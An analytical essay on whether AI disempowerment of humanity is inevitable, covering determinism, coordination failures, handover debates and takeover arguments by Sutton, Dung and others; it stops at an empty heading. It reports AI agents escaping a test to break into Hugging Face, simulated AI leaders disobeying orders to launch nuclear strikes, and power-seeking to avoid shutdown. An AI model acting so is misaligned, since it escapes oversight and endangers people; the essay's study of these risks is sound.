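# Is human disempowerment by AI inevitable? The charges of technological determinism and self-fulfilling prophecy

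## What does it mean to call human disempowerment by AI inevitable?

Human disempowerment by AI means that humanity lastingly loses the ability to decide its own future, and AI systems make the decisions instead. Some people who build AI regard this as inevitable. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who told her that "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point," he could see no other option for where humanity would go. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work. He said this was not the outcome he preferred, but it was much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies.

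In that remark, he predicts that superintelligence will come, because nobody can stop it now, and that permanent rule by AI will follow. He also judges that outcome better than extinction. A person could accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two. By saying "at this point", he suggests that people could have stopped superintelligence earlier.

Teslo found the attitude common in San Francisco, though he is one anonymous man and she had lived there for only three weeks when she wrote. People who know the industry better have also found it common. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI policy, calls it the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience in October that people hold the view not because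 they think it good: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball said he despised the consensus.

Critics bring two charges against predictions that AI will inevitably disempower humans. The first is that the predictions repeat technological determinism, which the critics regard as a discredited theory of history. The second is that the predictions help bring about the outcome by persuading people that resistance is hopeless. Whether either charge is justified depends a good deal on exactly what people are predicting.

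### What humanity would lose, and how

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks what sort of power people would lose. He starts with power over others, roughly the ability to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Holding such power does not by itself disempower anyone. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who sets the training and assigns positions with the players' consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to say that this coach disempowers the team. Bales distinguishes this from illegitimate power over people, which he calls domination. He suggests that one thing that plausibly makes power illegitimate is that its holder can use it against the interests of the people subject to it.

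People also have the power to do things, above all to build a decent life by getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding something worth doing. Bales uses "incapacitation" for the loss of this power. His remaining term is "disenfranchisement", in which humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Under a single human dictator, nearly everyone would be powerless, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in his sense because a human would still control those decisions.

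In this debate, disempowerment mainly means that humans permanently lose their say in decisions, which can happen without hardship. Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", a phrase repeated in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. A pet Labrador usually eats well and has company, but it has no say in where the family lives.

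Humanity could lose power to AI in three ways. In a takeover, AI systems seize power. In gradual displacement, firms, governments and individuals pass one task after another to AI until people no longer understand or direct what happens. Researchers call the full hypothesis gradual disempowerment. In a handover, people deliberately transfer control of society to AI systems they believe are aligned, meaning that the systems reliably serve human interests.

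The routes need different evidence. Bales writes only about takeover. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain substantial power and do not care about human flourishing, and asks whether disempowerment would follow. He concludes that it could in several ways, but that its most radical forms require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting that much power is speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. His argument is little help in judging handover, because advocates of handover start from the opposite assumption, that the AI does care. Handover is also harder to describe as inevitable, because somebody has to decide on it. Calling it inevitable means predicting that people will choose it, perhaps because every alternative has come to look worse.

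### Four claims under one word

Taken literally, "inevitable" means that disempowerment will happen whatever anyone does. The laboratory employee comes close to making this inevitability claim, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued publicly for another. If the claim is true, the sensible response is to prepare for disempowerment. Fatalism extends the same belief to everything that happens. The employee is not a thorough fatalist, because he treats it as still open whether people live under a benevolent AI or die. If that is open, some choices matter a great deal.

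A conditional forecast instead says that something will happen unless somebody takes a particular step. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made one in a series of public lectures in November 2026. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later.

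In 2024 Bales could call the case for AI power speculative, but Christiano was later able to cite an incident. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Christiano argues that the episode unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. These are large differences, and one may doubt how closely agents cheating on a test resemble agents trying to seize power. Christiano's forecast still leaves plenty of room for action, because roughly even odds are far from certainty, even without a slowdown. However, he thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high under realistic policies too.

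Other forecasts say that disempowerment will happen if states and firms keep competing as they do now. Ball describes the mechanism in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that OpenAI published with a note that the views are his own. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the manufacturing. If it outperforms rivals whose human staff use AI as an aid, human involvement only slows the business down, so managers and owners have a strong incentive to hand over control. If the same thing happens across the world economy, people give up their primacy in commerce even though nobody wanted that result. Economists and political scientists would call this a structural pressure, an incentive that comes from an actor's situation rather than its particular wishes.

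Ball does not think this outcome is inevitable. He told his Harvard audience that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the silent consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. This is a fair caution but weak evidence, because he is guessing what people would have forecast rather than checking forecasts they made. According to The Harvard Crimson, he also conceded that many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competition.

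In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the physicist Max Tegmark makes a similarly conditional forecast, putting the probability of losing control "way above 50%" in the next few decades if the world allows "a completely unfettered race". Such forecasts leave room for action only to the extent that people can change the competition. Readers who think nobody can restrain the race will therefore take Tegmark's forecast as a claim of inevitability, while those who think governments can regulate it will see a reason to do so.

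The most modest claim is that no single actor can prevent disempowerment. Jacob Coxon, who worked for three years on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, publicly accusing both of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the laboratories were "locked in a race to get there first". Townhall's *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (2026) also quotes him as "optimistic about the potential for coordination", that is, about several actors holding back together when none would do so alone. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements on pace between American laboratories more viable, but he was gloomier about a global race. Coxon's chief fear was death rather than the loss of control as such, but the same reasoning applies to disempowerment. The fact that the other laboratories would continue if one stopped does not show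 that they would all continue if they could agree to stop.

These claims are easy to confuse when it is unclear who "we" refers to. When the employee says that "we" cannot stop superintelligence, he may mean his own laboratory, the American companies taken together, or humanity. If he means his laboratory, he is probably right, but the claim is quite limited. Only the claim about humanity supports the resignation that Teslo heard in his voice, and it needs far more evidence than the claim about his laboratory.

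### The handover dispute of late 2026

Between October and December 2026, a public argument broke out over handing control to AI. Participants conflated whether people will do this with whether they should.

Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in Silicon Valley, made the best-known case that handover could be good. He distinguishes this from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans at their expense, which he opposes. He argues that a state exists to serve the people in it, so if AI systems could provide order, coordination and fair distribution better than human officials do, there is no more reason to keep humans in those posts than in any other service job. He also argues that handover could guard against tyranny. Would-be tyrants fail today partly because they need workers and soldiers, who may refuse them, and AI could replace both. Whoever commanded the machines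 could then use them to seize everything, unless the machines upheld democracy regardless of their orders, and relying on them to do that would already mean handing over the last safeguard.

Alexander describes several versions of handover, from mild to strong. In a mild one, an AI stands for election. In the strongest, which he titles "God", people have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, and he writes, in a passage Teslo quotes, that he would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He is claiming that handover would be good if alignment worked, so someone could accept his whole argument and still think that alignment will never work.

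Teslo objects that she cannot see what democracy would mean in such a world, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish an AI's benevolence to the necessary standard. Her objection about consent is most forceful against the strongest version. An electorate that votes an AI into office can still decide its own future if it can vote the AI out again, like the basketball team with its coach, but it loses that ability if it can never reverse the decision, however freely it chose. Teslo says she does not know whether handover will happen, and notes that working close to a technology does not make people much better at predicting its effects on society.

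The dispute reached the heads of the companies on November 25. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people who knew of internal discussions. She also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including his comment in February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI where lives and safety are at stake. She reported his view, too, that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

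Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. As Amanda Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios, which stood by its report, of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view on automating tasks was mixed, and he thought people might want limits on AI building its own successors.

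The distinction between governing and doing tasks applies to much of what Mills quoted, since letting software drive a car is not letting it rule. It applies less well to a passage she cites from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes a possible economy in which AI systems allocate resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans. Amodei presented this as only one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgement could derive from human values. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover remains a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been far more explicit. Even if a denial is sincere, gradual displacement happens through the automation of individual tasks, so a company can oppose government by AI and still sell the automation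 that leads to it.

Other AI companies share this difficulty. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with" such a handover, but he opened the same post by stating that superintelligence is arriving. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang also urged the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, and thought that a good future probably required all the companies to leave their "default path". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes Amodei complaining about rivals who repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". All three men had a commercial interest in AI, and Anthropic had gone public the week before.

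The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no real alternative to handover. He thinks most of their leaders know that handover is a bad and unwanted solution, but that the other proposed schemes are either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that is neither handover nor at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. He and the laboratory employee therefore largely agree about what follows once superintelligence exists, but they disagree about whether anyone can still decline to build it. The employee considers that question settled and can only hope for a kind ruler, whereas Mowshowitz thinks everything else depends on it.

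### The two charges and the reply

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that its development dictates how society changes. The employee's remark fits both parts of this definition, since the employee claims that superintelligence is coming because nobody can stop it and that society will have only one way to go once it arrives. The opposing view, constructivism, holds that social groups, interests and institutions shape which technologies people build and what those technologies do. For the charge of determinism to succeed, a critic has to show both that the theory is false and that the case for disempowerment depends on it. That dependence is far from obvious, because Ball's imagined company gives up human management in response to market incentives, and markets are among the institutions that constructivists say shape technology.

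A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it. Suppose every laboratory believes its rivals will build superintelligence whatever it does. Each then sees no point in stopping, so they all continue and the belief proves correct, even if they would all have stopped had they believed otherwise. A prediction can also be self-defeating. Christiano plainly hopes that his prediction will frighten people into slowing down and so prove false. The question to settle is which of these effects predictions of disempowerment have, and on whom.

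Defenders of the predictions reply that competitive pressures are real whether or not anyone talks about them, and that people cannot resist a pressure they have not identified. It is unclear whether naming the pressure helps people resist it or only convinces them that everyone else will give in. The effect may depend on the wording. People say both "nobody can stop this" and "no laboratory can stop this alone" about the same race, and a listener who believes the second still has a reason to try to coordinate with other laboratories.

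## How do the arguments for inevitability run?

Four arguments make up most of the case that humans cannot keep control of their future. Richard Sutton expects power to pass to whatever is most intelligent. The philosopher Leonard Dung expects AI to take over. Writers on national security describe states handing command to AI because they fear one another, and AI researchers describe people gradually losing influence as economies and governments stop needing them. Each argument has one premise that turns a warning about what could happen into a claim about what will happen.

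### Sutton's four steps

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an argument in four steps:

1. *No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.*
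2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Conclusion: succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

Sutton uses the word "inevitable" for step 4, but the inevitability depends on the premise in italics. Researchers could in principle stop once machines match people. Sutton can be sure that they will continue only if nobody can stop them all, and the only reason he gives for thinking nobody can is the lack of a unifying authority.

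He does not defend the claim that the most intelligent things gain power. Intelligence and power are only loosely connected among people. For example, physicists worked out how to build the atomic bomb, but politicians decided when to use it. The claim is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is very wide, as it is between humans and chimpanzees, and superintelligence might create a gap that large.

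Even if all four steps hold, disempowerment does not quite follow. Sutton allows that the successors may be augmented humans, in which case some humans would still decide humanity's future, though people without the augmentation might have no say. He told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad and that he wanted any change to be voluntary, though it is hard to see how people could refuse a succession that is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps but replied that succession could mean very different futures, and that he would want to know which one to expect before agreeing to it.

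Sutton is not worried. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends meeting it with courage and pride. This advice concerns how to feel about the conclusion and adds nothing to the argument for it.

### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

Dung wrote when GPT-4 was among the strongest AI models. He argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, most probably by killing everyone. His argument has five premises:

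1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. *If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.*
3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version, which pursues goals that its designers did not intend.
4. If someone builds misaligned AI of this kind, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
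5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Conclusion: AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity if it would succeed whenever it tried, so premise 5 is true almost by definition, apart from the date. Humanity is capable of building such an AI if the AI would come into existence once states, companies and other key actors put enough effort into building it and little enough into stopping it. Premise 2 is therefore a prediction that these actors will put in that much effort and do that little to stop it. The claim of inevitability depends on this prediction, because the other premises describe what people can build and what the machines would then do.

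Dung supports premise 1 mainly with the record of scaling, the practice of improving AI models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. He cites a forecast that the computing power available for training the largest models will grow by about ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. For premise 3, he argues that designers struggle both to specify everything people care about and to make an AI keep to its goals in unfamiliar situations. Every developer of such powerful AI would also have to succeed on the first attempt, because nobody could correct an AI that had already taken control.

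Premise 4 depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still benefit from disempowering the people who might switch it off. But powerful states mostly trade with weaker neighbours whose goals they do not share, because fighting is destructive and risky, and an AI with strange goals might trade with people for the same reason. Dung would reply that an AI strong enough to be sure of winning would lose little by fighting.

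Dung invites readers to put their own probabilities on the premises. Suppose a reader gives premise 1 an 80 per cent chance, gives each of the next three steps the same chance if the earlier ones have happened, and treats premise 5 as certain. The probability of disempowerment is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. This is a minimum, because humanity could also lose control in other ways, for instance if some group used an obedient AI to seize power. A reader who sees only a 30 per cent chance that anyone builds the AI, but agrees about everything else, arrives at about 15 per cent. Dung's conclusion uses the word "will", but his argument supports only a probability, which depends heavily on whether the reader thinks people can refrain from building the AI.

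### States that dare not keep humans in command

The argument from conflict between states appears in pieces across several works. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. No authority stands above states, so each must see to its own security.
2. As AI improves, a state that keeps humans in command loses to one that does not.
3. *Rival states cannot make and keep an agreement to leave humans in command.*
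4. Each state therefore hands more decisions to AI, which presses its rivals to hand over more in turn.

Conclusion: humans lose command everywhere, although no state wanted this.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) supplies much of the reasoning. It starts from the idea that states with no central authority over them compete for security even when they don't want to dominate. A modern military without AI would be outmatched, so governments come to rely on automated defence. The paper predicts a similar reliance in business, as Ball does. Control passes to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Eventually people lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods.

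Competition also raises the level of danger a government will accept. Before the first atomic test, some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, but they fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a more than ten per cent risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

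A writer in Small Wars Journal states premise 2 most starkly, claiming that in a war between militaries that both have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, the side that slows down to let humans intervene will have its forces "shattered". Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and now vice president of the Center for a New American Security, is more cautious. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that competitive pressure might force militaries to hand control to machines, but he expected the shift to take decades.

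Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the pressure on defence ministries to adopt AI. Commanders who compare human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper machines will "inevitably conclude" that the machines should replace the humans, and a ministry that declined to adopt them would look irresponsible. As AI takes over more functions, operations become too complex for anyone to oversee, so the human nominally in charge has little to contribute.

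Fujimoto and Benz also tell a story that counts against premise 2. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and reported a false alarm rather than an attack. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A military that responds within milliseconds will respond just as fast to false alarms. A state that keeps a human in command may lose a battle as a result, but it may also avoid a war that nobody intended. Its enemy would benefit too, so Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. Premise 2 holds for some kinds of combat, such as defence against swarms of missiles or drones, but it is much weaker for the decision to start a nuclear war.

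### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, need neither hostile states nor rebellious machines for their argument. They think that people could lose their influence while every AI system does what its owner asks. In outline:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people's work and thought.
2. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
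3. *Firms, states and individuals will adopt the substitute, because those who resist lose out to those who do not.*
4. Once these systems no longer need people, people lose most of their means of steering them.
5. Losses in one system weaken people's resistance in the others.

Conclusion: humanity lastingly loses its influence over its own future.

Kulveit and his co-authors summarise their case in six claims, which do not include the premise in italics. The claims mostly concern what would follow if societies came to rely less on people. They describe the pressure that makes this happen elsewhere in the paper, where they write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Without that pressure, societies could simply choose to avoid the danger they describe.

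The arguments begin with the economy. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers, and consumers account for roughly 70 per cent of spending. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide coffee because customers will pay for it, and customers can pay because they do useful work. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and with them their influence over what firms produce. Strikes also lose their force, because employers can use AI in place of the strikers.

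The workers' share long remained stable, even through electrification and the arrival of the computer, which can also count against the argument. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to decide which sum to do, and AI can increasingly decide that as well. They also present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. If events follow that pattern, workers will have the least reason to resist while they still have the power to do so.

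The same reasoning applies to states. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and his co-authors cite research suggesting that this need encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview. Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their rulers depend less on taxpayers. Those rulers tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and an automated security force would remove that check.

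History only partly supports this claim. Slave owners needed their slaves and treated them terribly, so being needed protects people only when they can withhold what they provide. Kulveit and his co-authors accept that societies that depended on people still did abhorrent things, and claim only that this dependence limited such abuses. Modern states support millions of pensioners who will never work again, but pensioners vote, have working relatives and live among people who expect to grow old. Their treatment is therefore weak evidence of how people would fare in a country where hardly anyone's work is needed, and no such country has existed.

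Culture is the most speculative part of the argument. Ideas and customs have needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on material to other AI systems could keep a harmful ideology going without that limit. The paper's example is Sydney, a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The authors call the actual harm small. People also did much of the spreading, so the example shows machines helping a cultural pattern survive rather than sustaining one alone.

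Kulveit and his co-authors give three reasons to doubt that these systems will protect one another through the state regulating firms and public opinion restraining the state. The first is that influence between systems can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes, and firms that profit from replacing workers could do the same.

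They also argue that protecting people in one part of society can weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If voters ask the same government to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they see and believe. Finally, they argue that the incentive to replace people exists in firms, governments and private life at once, so no part of society is left unaffected and able to rescue the rest.

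This reasoning shows only that rescue is not guaranteed. If the links between economy, state and culture are neutral towards human interests, as Kulveit and his co-authors say, people who still hold power in one can use it to regain power in another.

### The premise that competitors will not coordinate

All four arguments depend on competitors continuing to compete. In Sutton's argument, researchers press on because no authority unites them, and in Dung's, key actors put little effort into stopping. The rival states cannot agree to keep humans in command. Firms that resist automation lose out only while other firms do not resist too. Each argument treats the situation as close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Without this premise, each argument describes a danger that people could avoid by agreement.

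Sutton offers almost no support for the claim that coordination is impossible. No organisation speaks for humanity, but people can agree on one rule without agreeing on how to run the world. He also dislikes the sort of coordination that would prove him wrong. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he counts letters calling for a pause, efforts to align AI with people's goals and limits on computing power as calls for centralised control. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he urges people to "resist the calls for centralised control", which he fears would bring authoritarian or sclerotic government. That is a serious reason to oppose coordination, but it doesn't show that coordination is impossible.

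He prefers "decentralised cooperation", his term for people or machines with different goals working together for mutual benefit. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he called it more robust than a common purpose. A treaty that rival states each sign for their own benefit would fit that description rather well, so his politics allows for the agreement that the first step of his argument seems to exclude.

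Dung gives the fullest defence. He argues that companies and governments already pursue powerful AI because of its enormous commercial and military value. They may build an AI that could disempower humanity without wanting to, because the most powerful system they can build may turn out to have that ability. He adds that many groups will eventually be able to build such a system, because algorithms are hard to keep secret and computing gets cheaper, and that it would take only one reckless group to do so.

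Dung then answers three objections. The first is that states have held back from using nuclear weapons. He replies that one state did use them, others came close, and more countries have acquired them despite agreements. He also thinks AI would be harder to restrain, because nuclear weapons require large projects that others can observe, contribute little to economic growth and are obviously dangerous. The second objection is that nobody gains from building an AI that kills its builders. He replies that the danger is uncertain and some people will underestimate it. The third is that a damaging failure might frighten governments into stopping. He doubts that a useful warning will come, partly because a capable AI could wait until it was confident of success.

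These replies show that restraint would be difficult, and the most troubling is the one about ability spreading to more groups. But Dung says that this point applies "without dedicated countermeasures", and the disagreement is about countermeasures. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that governments can track advanced chips much as they track uranium, which would keep the number of capable groups smaller for longer. The attack on Hugging Face was a far milder warning than the disaster Dung had in mind, yet it made Coxon more hopeful about agreements between American laboratories. Dung also lists international cooperation among the ways to reduce the danger, so he cannot regard premise 2 as certain.

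Hendrycks and his co-authors dismiss a voluntary halt in a few sentences. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, that nobody could verify that the others had stopped, and that each side would carry on for fear of secret work elsewhere. This is a strong objection to a treaty based on trust, but their own proposal shows that rivals can hold back without trust. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. To keep this standoff stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate and to allow others some view into their data centres, which already takes a good deal of cooperation.

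The threat of sabotage would do little about the slow handover in premise 4 of the state-conflict argument. It is meant to deter a sudden bid for supremacy, but humans may lose command gradually, through thousands of ordinary purchases. Hendrycks and his co-authors in fact recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into command, though they say keeping meaningful human control is an unsolved problem.

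The best evidence that AI arms control is difficult comes from Fujimoto and Benz, who want it to succeed. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do in a crisis. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026.

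The handover itself could make agreements harder to keep. Fujimoto and Benz cite 2024 simulations in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In later simulations, some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. These models are now old, and models may act differently in a real war than in a role-playing exercise. But if a government cannot predict what its own AI adviser will recommend, it can hardly make promises to a rival about that advice.

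Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. His observation fits the premise, but it describes the situation in June 2026, and treaties usually look unlikely before they are negotiated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that governments may bring AI into warfare because of threats that AI sellers have exaggerated, and that the race "may itself be more rhetoric than reality". If so, part of the pressure comes from rivals' beliefs about one another, which can change.

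Kulveit and his co-authors argue that any limit on AI sacrifices something valuable, which gives firms an incentive to evade it, and that the incentive grows with the sacrifice. They add that if only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may be those in which people have the least power. They also cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who holds that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even where individuals are free to make uncompetitive choices. Because AI may give states new influence over what people think, citizens could find it harder to organise as disempowerment advances. If that is right, coordination gets harder with every year of delay, which is a reason to attempt it early.

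### Who argues only conditionally

Kulveit and his co-authors make a conditional forecast, although their paper can sound like a prophecy. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but that "it is currently possible to intervene". They propose measures ranging from taxes on AI revenue to mandatory human oversight, and think their success will depend on international coordination. Researchers in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) also urge people to prepare now for gradual disempowerment.

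The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closer to arguing for inevitability, though he ultimately rejects it. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he argues that a race to AGI can end in only four ways: an agreement or an outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy one another's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks a clean victory is almost impossible, because nuclear-armed rivals who saw one side about to win would attack first. He also thinks that if several sides reach superintelligence together, they will have raced too fast to keep it under control. He concludes that the race must end either in catastrophic conflict or in victory for AI.

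That conclusion leaves out agreement, the first item on Aguirre's own list. He sets it aside because each side expects the other to rush ahead, so neither can stop alone. But in a footnote he writes that the participants could escape by coming to see that they are in a "suicide race" that nobody can win. Each side would then prefer to stop if it was confident that the other would stop too, which game theorists call an assurance game. His example is the late Cold War, when the superpowers learned that even an unanswered nuclear attack could ruin the attacker through nuclear winter. This simplifies the history a little, since the two sides had signed major arms agreements in the 1970s, before scientists raised the prospect of nuclear winter. Still, he treats the race as a product of what its participants believe, and writes that the step from AGI to superintelligence is "not a law of nature".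 His practical conclusion is that people must not build AGI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state their conditional claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They share Dung's fear of misaligned AI and are more confident than he is that it would be fatal, but they reject his second premise, that someone will build whatever humanity is able to build. They call for an international ban on developing superintelligence, which would make no sense if they thought its arrival inevitable.

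## Has technological determinism been refuted?

If technology develops by its own logic, the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want could delay superintelligence but never prevent it. Most historians and sociologists of technology deny that technology develops this way. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) that scholars in these fields consider ideas about inevitability "laughable". But "technological determinism" refers to several theories, and evidence against one may not refute another. One of the best-known defences of technological determinism is also more cautious than the theory's reputation suggests.

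### Heilbroner's sequence of machines

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. He found two claims in it. One is that technology advances in a fixed order, so every society that develops it has to follow the same path. The other is that the technology of an age imposes certain social relations on the people who use it.

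He offered three pieces of evidence for the fixed order. Inventors working separately often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working at the edge of the same body of knowledge. Technology also makes no great leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Finally, many scientists would predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or 50 years, and they could hardly do so if inventions arrived at random.

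Heilbroner explained the order by arguing that people need both the knowledge to build something and industries capable of putting that knowledge to use. Hero of Alexandria invented a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. An engine that could drive a mill needed large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and even in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

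This is good evidence that some machines cannot come before others, but not that the later machines had to come at all. Some seventeen centuries passed between Hero's toy and Watt's engine. The scientists' willingness to predict is the weakest of the evidence, since Heilbroner himself cites a catalogue of embarrassing failures. He claimed a fixed order only for societies that want to develop productive technology, and he said that his evidence made the idea plausible without proving it.

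Heilbroner was even more cautious about social relations. A craftsman with hand tools could work at home and choose his hours, whereas a factory needed workers who came to one place and kept time with the machines, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union ran much the same machinery as the capitalist countries under a different political system. Heilbroner concluded that Marx would have been closer to the truth had he said that the steam-mill produces the industrial manager. He predicted that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but would not predict whether it would bring capitalists or commissars.

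Heilbroner also described how society acts on technology. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts began in France and then in England, but it did not catch on in either country because governments took too little interest and market demand was too weak. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner therefore recommended what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism", in which technology strongly influences society but does not determine everything.

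He thought technology had come to look like an independent force only in modern industrial societies. Markets were spreading machines with nobody in charge, and the institutions that might have guided this were "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. His determinism is therefore a conditional forecast that would no longer hold if people built those institutions, as he thought they could.

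### Bimber's three senses

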